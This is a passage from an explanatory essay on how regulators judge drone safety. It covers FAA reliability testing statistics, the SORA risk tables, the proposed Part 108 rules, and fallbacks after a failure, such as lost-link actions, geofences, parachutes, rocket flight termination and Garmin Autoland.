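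Another commenter asked what percentage of failures would be acceptable, and the FAA answered that none would be. The Small UAV Coalition, a trade group, objected to restarting the count after a single failure. It wanted applicants to be able to continue the count once they had found the cause and shown that they had fixed it. It also argued that a drone that detects a problem and lands somewhere safe should not fail. The FAA kept its rule on both points. One awkward result of the second decision is that a drone that lands early in an empty field because of a fault fails the test, while one that flies home with the same fault passes.

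### What a clean test shows

Suppose that a drone fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it flies n hours without failing is e^(−λn). To find the worst failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the drone would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper confidence bound, and the true rate may be far lower.

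The table applies this to the probability limits for airliner systems. It counts every failure as the kind in question, and the last column is based on a single aircraft flying continuously.

| Class of failure | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
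| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years to accumulate the roughly 3 billion hours in the last line. The FAA doesn't require that much testing for low-risk drones. When a commenter asked whether the tests were meant to show compliance with a numerical safety target, the FAA said only that the applicant should demonstrate reliability by accumulating successful hours.

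A drone company can feasibly run a test of about 3,000 hours, but passing it is hard. A design that fails on average once in 4,300 hours is well within the bound of one failure in 1,000 hours, yet it has only an even chance of finishing the test without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, the company needs a design that fails about once in 58,000 hours.

Statistically, the test did not have to require zero failures. About 4,700 hours with one failure supports the same upper bound on the failure rate as 3,000 hours with none, so the FAA could have allowed one failure and required a longer test. The trade group instead wanted to change the design and keep the hours already flown, but those hours were flown with the old design.

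The rule that every flight must be counted matters more. A drone that fails on average once in 1,000 hours has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-hour test. If its maker could run the test 14 times and report only the best result, the chance of reporting a pass would rise to 51%.

A clean test can also be used to estimate how soon a failure might follow approval. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the computer scientists Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that if a system has run for some time without failing, an observer with no other information should give it an even chance of running for as long again before its first failure. A fleet of 100 drones that each fly five hours a day would match a 3,000-hour test in six days, so an observer who knew only that the test was clean should give even odds on a failure within the first week of service.

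### Three assumptions behind the number

The 3/n bound applies only if the test conditions represent real service. The FAA requires a mix of routes and flights typical of the planned operation, including the radio interference the drone would meet there. Such a mix contains few extreme conditions, so the applicant has to add flights at the limits. ASTM sets a minimum of three flights for most of these conditions, such as flying at night or at 105% of maximum takeoff weight. With 95% confidence, three flights without a failure rule out only a failure probability above 63% per flight. Three night flights therefore show that the drone can fly at night, but it would take hundreds to show that it does so reliably.

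Each flight hour must also be an independent trial. Software fails at random only because its inputs from the outside world vary unpredictably. A drone that flies one route a thousand times in calm weather largely repeats the same trial, and 20 drones flying over the same town at once share their weather, satellite signals and software. In both cases, the hours provide less evidence of reliability than the same number of independent hours would.

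Flight tests can also miss failures caused by wear. ASTM requires at least three drones in the test, and if they share 3,000 hours equally, none flies more than 1,000. The test is then unlikely to reveal that a motor bearing tends to fail after 1,500 hours. The FAA therefore also requires a tested life limit for the airframe, and replacement times or mandatory maintenance for every part whose failure could bring the drone down.

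Finally, ASTM requires the hardware and software configuration to stay fixed throughout the test. EASA pointed out that a program with a large number of flight hours would limit later changes, and the FAA replied that it was still developing procedures for such changes. This is a serious problem for a maker that may want to update its software every few weeks. Strictly speaking, an update resets the count of flight hours to zero. To keep the old hours, the maker has to argue that the change can't affect safety, which requires the kind of software analysis that the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

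### Attempts to get to one in a billion faster

Engineers have looked for ways around the table's last line since well before drones. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reviewed the main ones in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and concluded that none worked.

Testing more copies of a system at once doesn't shorten the wait for a failure enough to be practical. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait to see one failure in a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait was 1.1 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

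Testing can be sped up by skipping the wait between inputs, but this helps only systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can check each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes 1.3 years. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs per second, so there is little waiting time to skip.

A third approach is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which removing six faults cut one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing lengthened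 the average interval between failures less than fourfold. Programmers first find the faults that cause frequent failures, leaving the ones that rarely do. Any fix can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

Redundancy doesn't avoid the need for long tests, because proving by experiment that redundant programs fail independently would take as long as testing the system's reliability directly. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, each version errs once in a million runs, and the system follows the majority. At one run per second, Butler and Finelli put the chance of system failure at about one in 100 million per hour if the versions err independently. If they don't, it could be as high as one in 100. Knight and Leveson had already tested the assumption of independence by running 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed together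 far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, partly because different programmers make mistakes on the same hard cases.

### Adding what engineers already know

Nobody approves an aircraft on test hours alone, and the most serious objection to these calculations is that they leave out everything else the regulator knows. For example, engineers may have used the same autopilot for years, or the company may have a long record of sound designs. Bayesian statistics can combine such prior evidence with test results, and Littlewood and Strigini themselves preferred this approach.

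In a simple version of their model, prior evidence works like extra failure-free hours. If the prior evidence is worth b hours and the test adds n, the probability of running another t hours without failure is:

(b + n) / (b + n + t)

With no prior evidence, b is zero and the result is the even chance described earlier. If a regulator wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours and the applicant can test for only 1,000, b must be 999,000. The regulator has to believe almost the whole claim before the test begins, because the test contributes only 0.1 percent of the total.

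Earlier products can support such a strong belief only if the new one is similar, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. A company's record also provides limited support. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, that the next product falls short.

Expert judgment runs into a similar limit. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, studied how to draw cautious conclusions from an expert's stated confidence. A small example shows the difficulty. An expert is 99% sure that a safety device fails less than once in 100,000 uses. If the expert is wrong, the device might in the worst case fail every time:

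0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

The cautious claim is therefore one failure in 100 uses, and almost all of that figure comes from the expert's own doubt. On this reasoning, an expert could support a figure of one in a billion only if their chance of being wrong were about one in a billion or less.

Some of the replies have merit. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible. The value of these tests depends on the accuracy of the simulator and of the program that decides whether each answer was right. A simulated drone, for example, meets only the gusts that someone thought to model. Littlewood and Strigini also argued that good development practice is evidence that a program may contain no faults at all, which is a different claim from a low failure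 rate and can be easier to defend. That claim suits a short, simple program such as a run-time monitor far better than a neural network with millions of weights.

Littlewood and Strigini said their 1993 paper set no fixed limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its makers can afford to collect. Other writers had cited the paper for a limit such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini did recommend avoiding designs that depend on extremely reliable software. Britain's nuclear regulator, for instance, would not let plant designers assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. The FAA's low-risk route follows similar logic, since a modest failure rate is tolerable when each failure can do only limited harm.

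### Few certificates, many exemptions

Matternet (2022) announced in September that its M2 delivery drone had received a type certificate after a four-year evaluation, the first in the United States for a non-military unmanned aircraft. The company did not say how many hours the tests took and mentioned only "thousands of flights". Even if there were 10,000 flights and none failed, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate would be about one per 3,300 flights. Matternet reported that its technology had made more than 20,000 commercial flights by then, which at that rate would have included about six failures. The company said the evaluation "proves the safety and reliability" of the M2, which is more than a test of that size can show.

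The route produced few certificates after that. By the end of March 2022 the FAA had published final criteria for all ten designs in its first group. One of them, the Optimus 1-EX from the Israeli company Airobotics, received its certificate in 2023. The FAA was still using the method in January 2024, when it issued criteria for the Hummingbird, a delivery drone from Google's sister company Wing. By then Wing had needed an extension because it had not obtained a certificate within three years of applying (FAA, 2024).

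The FAA first estimated that the process would take 90 days. ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022) reports on several applicants that researchers from three American colleges followed through the process for nearly two years. One applicant withdrew after 20 months, and another had spent 25 months without starting its demonstration flights.

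Most of this delay had little to do with flying. ASSURE found that the FAA sometimes took more than three months to review a single manual, repeatedly replaced its project managers and changed document templates after applicants had filled them in. The FAA also changed how it set the required number of test hours, which disrupted budgets and test plans. Applicants had expected a simple test but had to go through a full certification program, including approval of their factories. The FAA wanted detailed drawings of parts that applicants had bought from suppliers, and some suppliers wouldn't provide them. Most of the companies had no background in aviation. One that did, as a military supplier, considered the effort out of proportion to the risk and the likely return.

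Meanwhile, operators could start work under section 44807, a federal law that lets the Secretary of Transportation decide case by case that a drone can fly safely without an airworthiness certificate. According to Matternet, several drones, including its own, had been carrying goods for payment under exemptions while the FAA evaluated them. Amazon began delivering to customers with the MK27-2 under an exemption in December 2022. Most delivery companies didn't wait for certification, probably because an exemption let them earn revenue at once, while a certificate was expected to make new routes easier to approve later. A company that was still improving its drone also had little reason to freeze the design for a test of uncertain length.

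## Operating limits that reduce who can be harmed

A company that can't prove its drone rarely crashes can still make a crash less likely to kill anyone by flying where there are few people. Regulators turn such choices into binding operating limits. These limits lower the reliability the aircraft needs, without making it more reliable.

### How much a limit buys

The expected number of deaths on the ground per flight hour is roughly the product of four numbers: how often the drone crashes, how many people there are per square kilometer, how large an area the falling drone hits, and how likely a person is to die if struck. As an illustration, take a drone that crashes once in 1,000 hours over an area with 1,000 people per square kilometer. It hits 5 square meters of ground, or 0.000005 square kilometers, and a fifth of the people it strikes die:

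0.001 × 1,000 × 0.000005 × 0.2 = 10⁻⁶ deaths per flight hour

On average, 200 such crashes would hit one person and 1,000 would kill one. In the table, only the density changes. The last column gives the crash rate that would cause one death per million hours.

| People per square kilometer | Deaths per flight hour with this drone | Crash rate that would meet the target |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 5 hours |
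| 50 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 50 hours |
| 500 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 500 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| 5,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 5,000 hours |
| 50,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50,000 hours |

Moving flights from a dense city center to farmland with 50 people per square kilometer reduces the risk as much as making the drone a thousand times more reliable, and it is far easier to prove. Under the 3/n bound for flight tests, the farmland flights would need 150 hours without a failure, and the city flights would need 150,000.

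In the first row, a drone that crashes every five hours would meet the target only if it always crashed in the forest. If a fault sends it toward the nearest town, the population density used in the calculation no longer applies. A limit on where the aircraft may fly therefore needs its own evidence that the aircraft will stay inside that area.

A target per flight hour also doesn't limit total harm. A thousand drones flying ten hours a day would log 3.65 million hours a year and could be expected to kill three or four people in that time, even if each drone met the target.

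### The international method

Regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia have adopted a method built on this kind of calculation, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). It comes from JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators. The current version, JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), lists contributors from the FAA and the Chinese regulator as well as from Zipline, DJI and other drone companies. A Wing employee and a Swiss regulator co-led the task force for the main text. According to EASA (2023), version 2.5 gave the ground risk assessment a quantitative basis.

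The European Union adopted this version in September 2025, in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). It applies to the "specific" category, which lies between low-risk flights that need no individual approval and flights that need full certification. The target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the target is fewer than one collision per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly avoid each other by sight, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.

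JARUS chose these values so that drones would put uninvolved people at no greater risk than crewed aviation does. The accident data behind that comparison may need revision, because the UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, the British version of the method, mentions a joint effort with JARUS to update the data.

An operator first describes the flights and draws three zones. The drone normally stays in the innermost zone. Around that zone is a contingency volume, where the crew must bring the drone back or land it. Beyond that is a ground buffer, where the drone should come down if the crew loses control. EASA's definition of loss of control includes any situation whose outcome "highly relies on providence".

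The operator then looks up the ground risk class using the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density anywhere in the three zones, so a single apartment block can determine the class for a whole route.

| People per square kilometer | Up to 1 m, 25 m/s | Up to 3 m, 35 m/s | Up to 8 m, 75 m/s | Up to 20 m, 120 m/s | Up to 40 m, 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uninvolved people | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
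| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA | Outside SORA | Outside SORA |

Each step down the table usually means a tenfold increase in population density and adds one class. Closing the ground to the public has a large effect. An aircraft 40 meters across gets class 3 over closed ground, one class lower than a 1-meter drone over a thinly populated residential area.

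### One operation through the tables

Suppose a company wants to deliver packages, out of its pilots' sight, over a suburb with up to 3,000 people per square kilometer. Its drone is 2.5 meters across and flies at up to 30 meters per second (108 km/h). The table puts this operation in ground risk class 6.

The company can lower the class with mitigations. If most people under the route are indoors and the drone wouldn't break through a roof, the company can subtract one point. It can subtract another one or two for a parachute that softens the impact, depending on how well it can show that the parachute works. EASA intends each point to stand for roughly a tenfold reduction in risk. With one point off for the roofs and one for the parachute, the drone is in class 4.

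Air risk has four classes, from *a*, for airspace that crewed aircraft hardly ever use, to *d*, for the busiest. Suppose the suburb's airspace starts in class *c*. The company restricts its flights to hours and areas with little other traffic, and the authority accepts class *b*. The drone still needs a way to detect and avoid other aircraft, but EASA accepts simpler technology in class *b*. At low altitude, the drone would mostly avoid collisions by descending quickly to a height where crewed aircraft don't fly.

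The two classes together determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), which runs from I to VI.

| Air risk class | Ground 1–2 | Ground 3 | Ground 4 | Ground 5 | Ground 6 | Ground 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| *b* | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| *c* | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| *d* | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The delivery company gets level III. Up to this level, the national authority may accept a statement from the manufacturer that the design meets the requirements. At level IV, EASA has to examine the design and issue a verification report, and at levels V and VI the drone needs a type certificate. Without the parachute the company would be at level IV, and without the credit for roofs as well it would be at level V and need a type certificate instead of a manufacturer's statement.

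This relies heavily on the parachute. Subtracting a point for each mitigation amounts to multiplying their effects, which is valid only if they work independently of each other and of the fault that caused the crash. A parachute powered by the same battery as the motors may fail along with them. For a drone at level III or below, EASA must issue its own verification report on the parachute only if the operator claims the highest level of robustness for it.

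A measure's robustness depends on how much it reduces the risk and on assurance, which is how certain the regulator can be that it does. The lower of the two determines the rating, so an excellent parachute with weak evidence gets a low rating. For low assurance, the applicant only has to declare that the measure is good enough. Medium assurance normally requires supporting evidence, and for high assurance the authority or a body it designates checks the claim.

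The SAIL then sets the required robustness for 17 safety objectives. At level III, only the objective on operating procedures requires high robustness. Nine objectives require medium robustness, including crew training, maintenance and fitness for duty. Six require low robustness, including a design that takes system safety and reliability into account. The company doesn't have to show that essential components meet an airworthiness design standard. Much of the evidence at this level is therefore about the operator rather than the aircraft. At level VI, all 17 objectives require high robustness.

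### Keeping the drone inside its limits

SORA deals with runaway drones through a separate containment requirement. The operator calculates how far the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed (5.4 kilometers in this case) and estimates the average population density of the surrounding area out to that distance. EASA uses the average here because a runaway drone could go in any direction.

EASA's example of this step is a drone of the same size and speed at level III, with 1,000 to 4,000 people per square kilometer in the surrounding area. Low containment is enough, but the surrounding area may not average more than 50,000 people per square kilometer, and no outdoor gathering of more than 40,000 people may take place within a kilometer of the flights. The operator therefore has to keep track of concerts and football matches next to its routes as well as under them.

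The containment requirement becomes stricter as the evidence about the drone becomes weaker. Next to a very densely populated area, a drone at level I or II may need high containment, while one at level V needs only low containment. An operator can't avoid proving its drone reliable by flying over an empty field if a fault could carry the drone into a city.

Finally, the operator assembles everything into a portfolio that serves as its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the flights are safe enough. That argument omits some harms. SORA doesn't yet cover collisions between two drones, and it leaves damage to power stations and other critical infrastructure to a separate assessment. It counts deaths but not injuries, partly because deaths are almost always reported.

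### Where design approval ends

SORA leads to an operational approval, but it also determines how much the regulator needs to know about the design. In the European Union, EASA checks the design, while national authorities check the operation and the crew. The same drone may need only a manufacturer's statement to deliver in a village but a type certificate to deliver in a city.

In the United States, the type certificate covers the design and the limits that apply to every aircraft built to it. Operational approval comes later and can add conditions for a particular operator. When the FAA drew up its criteria for Amazon's MK27-2, it first planned to make the highest population density covered by the flight tests an operating limit on the type certificate.

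The FAA dropped this plan because density figures count only residents and because altitude and airspeed also affect what boundary is safe. The certificate's limits now come from the operating environment described in the applicant's concept of operations. These limits can fit real routes better, but they are harder for outsiders to judge than a density limit, which anyone can compare with a map.

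EASA had asked how a density limit on the certificate fitted with SORA, which lets operators lower the ground risk by other means. The FAA declined to make the comparison because SORA leads to an operational approval, not a type certificate. SORA has the same problem with population figures. EASA warns that census maps may show commercial and industrial areas as empty when they are full of people during the day. Authorities can require corrections, and operators can propose them using satellite images or on-site inspections.

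The FAA first proposed to certify the control station as well as the drone. In July 2021, it decided that the type certificate should cover only the part that flies. The control station and the communication links became "associated elements", outside the approved design.

The drone can't fly safely without its ground equipment, so the FAA approves either particular equipment or minimum specifications for it, and lists these as an operating limit in the certificate's data sheet and the flight manual. An operator that uses a weaker radio than the specification allows breaks a limit, just as it would by flying too high.

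This arrangement should make it easier to replace a control station without reopening the design approval. The drawback is that the FAA's production and maintenance rules apply only to the drone, although the ground equipment performs some of the functions an onboard pilot would. The FAA will instead assess that equipment, including its cybersecurity, as part of the operational approval.

Operating limits can also replace design features. If a drone has no protection against lightning, its flight manual must forbid flights in weather where lightning is possible. When an association of agricultural pilots asked for measures to prevent midair collisions, the FAA replied that operating limits, such as those on area and airspace, would reduce the risk, rather than equipment built into the drone. Such limits work only where crewed aircraft seldom fly, but crop dusters and helicopters regularly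 fly at the same heights as delivery drones.

### The limits in Part 108

The proposed Part 108 would replace individually negotiated limits with standard ones. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, flights would stay at or below 400 feet and start from access-controlled sites. A drone could weigh up to 1,320 pounds, including its load. DLA Piper gives the top speed as 87 knots (161 km/h). A drone at the maximum weight and speed would have a kinetic energy of about 440,000 foot-pounds, nearly 18 times the ceiling for low-risk drones certified through durability and reliability testing.

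The proposal also uses population density, but to limit the operation instead of the design. It has five categories, from remote areas to major downtowns, and restrictions and required technology increase with density. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) identifies the population data as LandScan USA. The highest category covers everything within half a mile of a map cell containing at least 2,500 people. Drones could fly over people in all five categories, but not over large open-air gatherings such as concerts or crowded parks.

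Operators would also need the FAA's approval for each area, and would have to give its boundaries and the approximate number of daily flights. Operators with smaller fleets of lighter drones doing lower-risk work would need a permit, which the FAA could issue quickly. Those with larger fleets, or with heavier or faster drones, would need a certificate. For that, the FAA would review the operation thoroughly and require a training program and a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards. Considering fleet size makes sense because a target set per flight hour doesn't change with the number of drones.

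### Objections to self-declaration

Under Part 108, manufacturers' declarations would replace the usual type and airworthiness certificates. Manufacturers would test their drones against industry standards and develop the operating limits themselves. The FAA expects this to reduce costs and speed up progress.

European regulators also accept manufacturers' statements, but under SORA only below level IV. The FAA describes a single acceptance process for the aircraft and applies the extra restrictions for dense areas to the operation. The same declaration would therefore cover an aircraft with a flaw the manufacturer missed, whether it flew over a desert or a downtown.

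In the Amazon case, the Air Line Pilots Association objected to lighter scrutiny and wanted the failure analysis that airliners undergo. Daleo, in *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal*, reports that the union and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) fear the new proposal would increase the risk to crewed aircraft. Their complaints include relaxed training and oversight for drone operators.

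At meetings with the FAA in January 2026, some industry representatives argued that drone technology changes too fast for rules that prescribe particular equipment. This is a good argument for standards that specify a result and leave the method open, but a weaker one for letting manufacturers judge their own compliance, since an independent inspector could also check against such standards.

The FAA has accepted declarations since 2004 for light-sport airplanes, small recreational aircraft that for most of that time were also limited to 1,320 pounds. But someone who buys a light-sport airplane has good reason to check the manufacturer's claims closely because they will be sitting in it, while people who live under a delivery route don't choose the drone that flies over them.

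### Who gives way

According to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), more than half of the roughly 3,100 comments discussed the plan to give drones the right of way over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position, except in certain places. Critics said that rules that change from place to place would confuse pilots, and they doubted that crewed aircraft could yield to drones in practice. The Air Line Pilots Association had already pointed out in the Amazon case that most drones are hard to see from another aircraft. A helicopter flying at 100 knots and a drone approaching it head-on at 87 knots close by 96 meters every second, which leaves little time to spot something two meters wide.

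AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* notes that aircraft that don't broadcast have the right of way today. Under the proposal, they would keep it only in the excepted places. In two of these, busy controlled airspace and the densest areas, drones would have to carry equipment that can detect aircraft that don't broadcast.

Some commenters replied that such equipment was too expensive and its safety value unproven. Many preferred wider use of broadcasting by crewed aircraft, and some said that requiring it at low altitude was the only workable protection. Commenters showed great interest in cheap portable transmitters. A smaller group thought that drone operators should bear more of the cost because they were the newcomers. At the January meetings, some industry participants supported mandatory detection equipment, while others doubted that the standard broadcasting system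 was practical everywhere at low altitude.

The FAA considered requiring all crewed aircraft below 500 feet to broadcast their position, but left this out of the proposal because of the cost and burden. As a result, a helicopter pilot may be legally required to give way to a drone they can't see. Without broadcasting or detection to help prevent a collision, the right-of-way rule mainly determines who was at fault. SORA makes the drone operator responsible for detecting and avoiding crewed aircraft wherever they are likely enough to matter.

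In January, the FAA reopened comments for 14 days and asked, among other things, how soon alternative transmitters could reach the US market. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported gaps in the FAA's planning for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft, according to Ryan. The final rule went to the White House on July 10 and was still under review on December 3.

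## Automatic fallbacks after a failure or a lost link

Operating limits reduce the number of people near an aircraft when something goes wrong, but they don't determine what the aircraft does next. A pilot on board would decide that when the fault occurred. The designers of an unmanned aircraft have to choose its fallbacks in advance, without knowing what will fail or where.

### What a fallback needs

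A fallback has to meet four conditions. The aircraft must still be able to reach a safe state, so an empty field three kilometers away doesn't help a drone that has only enough battery to fly two kilometers. Something must detect the problem early enough for the aircraft to get there. The fallback must still work after the fault that made it necessary, so a parachute meant for battery failure can't rely on that battery for its release. It must also rarely activate when nothing is wrong.

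Even a very low false-alarm rate can cause many unnecessary emergency landings. Suppose a monitor checks a drone ten times a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm on each check. At 36,000 checks an hour, it would order an unnecessary landing about every 28 hours. If real emergencies arise once in 10,000 hours, there would be 360 unnecessary landings for each necessary one. If one emergency landing in a hundred ended in a crash, false alarms would cause three or four crashes for every real emergency. Designers can require several bad readings in a row before starting the fallback, but this leaves less time to reach safety.

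### Losing the command link

Under the FAA's criteria, Amazon's MK27-2 delivery drone must respond to a lost link "automatically and immediately" with a predetermined action, which the flight manual must describe. The FAA allows four kinds of action, and each can fail differently.

| Action | What the drone might do | What could make it unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | Return home or finish its route | It can't navigate, or nobody can warn it of a hazard ahead |
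| Loiter | Circle and wait for the link to return | The battery runs low, so it needs another action to follow |
| Landing | Come down at a site chosen beforehand | Someone is standing there |
| Termination | Shut off its motors and fall | There are people below |

The applicant defines how weak the link must become before it counts as lost, and must show by testing that this threshold is acceptable. The drone may not take off when the link is below that threshold. One commenter asked the FAA to require the fallback only after 60 seconds without a link, because drones would otherwise keep abandoning flights over brief interruptions. The FAA kept its requirement that the fallback begin "immediately". A drone cruising at 60 knots covers 1.85 kilometers in 60 seconds, so a long wait could use up the whole margin between its route and a town. An applicant can still prevent many false activations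 by setting a sensible threshold.

A fault is harder to handle when it takes away both the command link and the drone's means of responding to its loss. A radio jammer near the route could block both the link and satellite navigation, and a drone that relies on satellite navigation to fly home then couldn't return. The Air Line Pilots Association asked the FAA to address losing both at once. The FAA answered that its criteria already did, because the drone must carry out its predetermined action whenever the operator loses control, whatever the cause. But the required failure tests list the link and satellite navigation separately, and the FAA didn't add a combined test. An applicant could therefore pass each test with a drone that can handle losing either one but not both.

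These tests are the main evidence that a low-risk drone's fallbacks work. The applicant has to cause probable failures of the motors, the command link, satellite navigation, the control station and any flight-control part that has no backup. The drone must not go out of control or leave its permitted area. Each test must be done at the critical phase of flight and with the largest number of drones per pilot, which for Amazon is 20. The FAA exempts parts whose failure would inevitably bring the aircraft down. Its example is an airplane's wing spar, the beam that holds up the wing. No fallback can help once the spar breaks, so the applicant has to rely on inspections and timely replacement.

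Emergency equipment can be left out of this testing because, as the FAA told EASA, anything not needed in normal operation requires no test of its specific function. If a drone's planned response to a motor failure is to release a parachute, the failure test will show whether the parachute opens. But if the parachute is an extra, the drone can get its type certificate without anyone having opened the parachute. That is reasonable as long as nobody counts on the parachute, but it becomes a problem if an operator later cites the certificate as evidence that the parachute protects people on the ground.

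When a large unmanned aircraft loses its command link in shared airspace, controllers have to move other traffic out of its way, so they need to know where it will go and when it will turn. Delivery drones flying below 400 feet mostly avoid this problem. NASA's *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures* uses fast computer simulations to examine it for regional cargo flights, and describes the work as a foundation for further verification of the procedures.

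### Geofences and parachutes

A geofence is a software boundary that the aircraft may not cross. The Air Line Pilots Association wanted the FAA to require one on the MK27-2, but the FAA left it optional because there are other ways to contain a drone. An applicant that wants approval for a geofence must show through testing that it works in all operating conditions.

The geofence has to act well before the drone reaches the edge. Suppose a winged drone flies straight at the boundary at 30 meters per second, and it takes one second to detect the problem and start a turn. In a level turn at a bank angle of 30 degrees, the turn radius is:

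30² / (9.81 × tan 30°) ≈ 159 meters

The drone travels 30 meters during the delay and another 159 meters toward the boundary during the turn, so the geofence must act at least 189 meters before the boundary. A tailwind of 10 meters per second would raise this to about 280 meters. A delivery to a customer 200 meters inside the boundary could then trigger the fallback. The operator has to give up some of its delivery area, slow the drone near the boundary or accept a smaller margin.

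Most geofences also depend on the position the drone calculates for itself. If false satellite signals shift that position by a kilometer, the drone can leave its permitted area without triggering the geofence. A spare satellite receiver protects against a broken receiver, but not against a false signal that reaches both.

Parachutes have different weaknesses. They need enough height to open, and they don't control where the aircraft lands. A drone descending from 100 meters at 5 meters per second takes 20 seconds to land, and a 10-meter-per-second wind would carry it 200 meters in that time. A parachute that opens by mistake can bring a working drone down on a road. The FAA therefore requires designs to guard against ending a flight inadvertently.

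### Destroying a rocket that goes off course

Rockets have much more detailed rules for flight termination. If a rocket heads toward a populated area, a flight safety system shuts down the engines or breaks up the rocket so that the debris falls where few people are. On many rockets, an onboard computer does this without waiting for a command from the ground.

US rules for commercial launches, collected in eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, allow at most one expected casualty among the general public per 10,000 launches. Suppose a rocket goes off course once in 50 launches and would cause half a casualty on average each time if nothing stopped it. The expected number of casualties per launch is then:

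1/50 × 0.5 = 0.01

That is a hundred times the limit. With a flight safety system that fails once in 1,000 times, the expected number falls to 0.00001, a tenth of the limit, provided the debris from a successful termination adds little. An unreliable rocket can therefore meet the rule with a fairly reliable fallback. But if the fallback worked only nine times in ten, the expected number would be 0.001, ten times the limit.

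The reliability the FAA requires depends on how much harm a failure could do. If a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 casualties on average, the flight safety system must have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence. The part on the rocket and any part on the ground must each meet this standard. For failures that would cause between 0.001 and 0.01 casualties on average, the FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft published for comment that May, proposes 0.900 at the same confidence.

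To show a reliability of 0.999 by trials alone, a company would need 2,995 activations in a row without a failure. For 0.900 it would need 29. Each activation would destroy a rocket, so 2,995 trials are impractical, and the evidence comes mainly from design analysis and component tests. Under the draft guidance, the FAA would consider the 0.900 figure met if the applicant followed its design rules, tested the components and checked the whole system before flight. Both figures therefore depend largely on the engineers' model of how the parts fail.

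The launch rules and the draft guidance are more explicit than the drone criteria about the conditions for a fallback. When operators set the limits at which the system must act, they must allow for the delay between crossing a limit and the system's activation. The system must also act before the rocket reaches a condition that could disable it. Operators must plan for the loss of valid tracking data and avoid terminating a flight when that would put the public at greater risk than letting the rocket continue.

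If the termination equipment can't survive the conditions in which it may have to act, the safety analysis must treat its reliability as zero, even if it performs well on a test bench. The FAA's definition of reliability also includes not destroying a healthy rocket. The draft doesn't cover the software in automated termination units, which determines whether to end the flight when nobody on the ground does.

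Termination works for a rocket because the operator has cleared the area below and nobody is on board. A delivery drone over a suburb has people beneath it, and a passenger aircraft such as the EHang EH216-S has people inside it as well.

### Landing an airplane without its pilot

Garmin Autoland shows how much a fallback has to do when destroying the aircraft isn't an option. Garmin, a US maker of aircraft electronics, designed it for small airplanes whose pilot has become incapacitated. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, it can start in three ways. A pilot or passenger can activate it by hand. It can start automatically if the system detects erratic flying, steadies the airplane and gets no response from the pilot. It can also start if the pilot doesn't respond after an automatic emergency descent, which begins when cabin pressure becomes too low.

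Autoland then searches for a suitable airport within reach, based on factors such as runway length, wind, weather, terrain and remaining fuel. It sends an emergency radio code and a spoken mayday, then waits 25 seconds so that air traffic controllers can move other aircraft out of the way. Another message gives the airplane's position, the airport and runway, and the minutes until landing. The system flies the approach, lands, brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engine.

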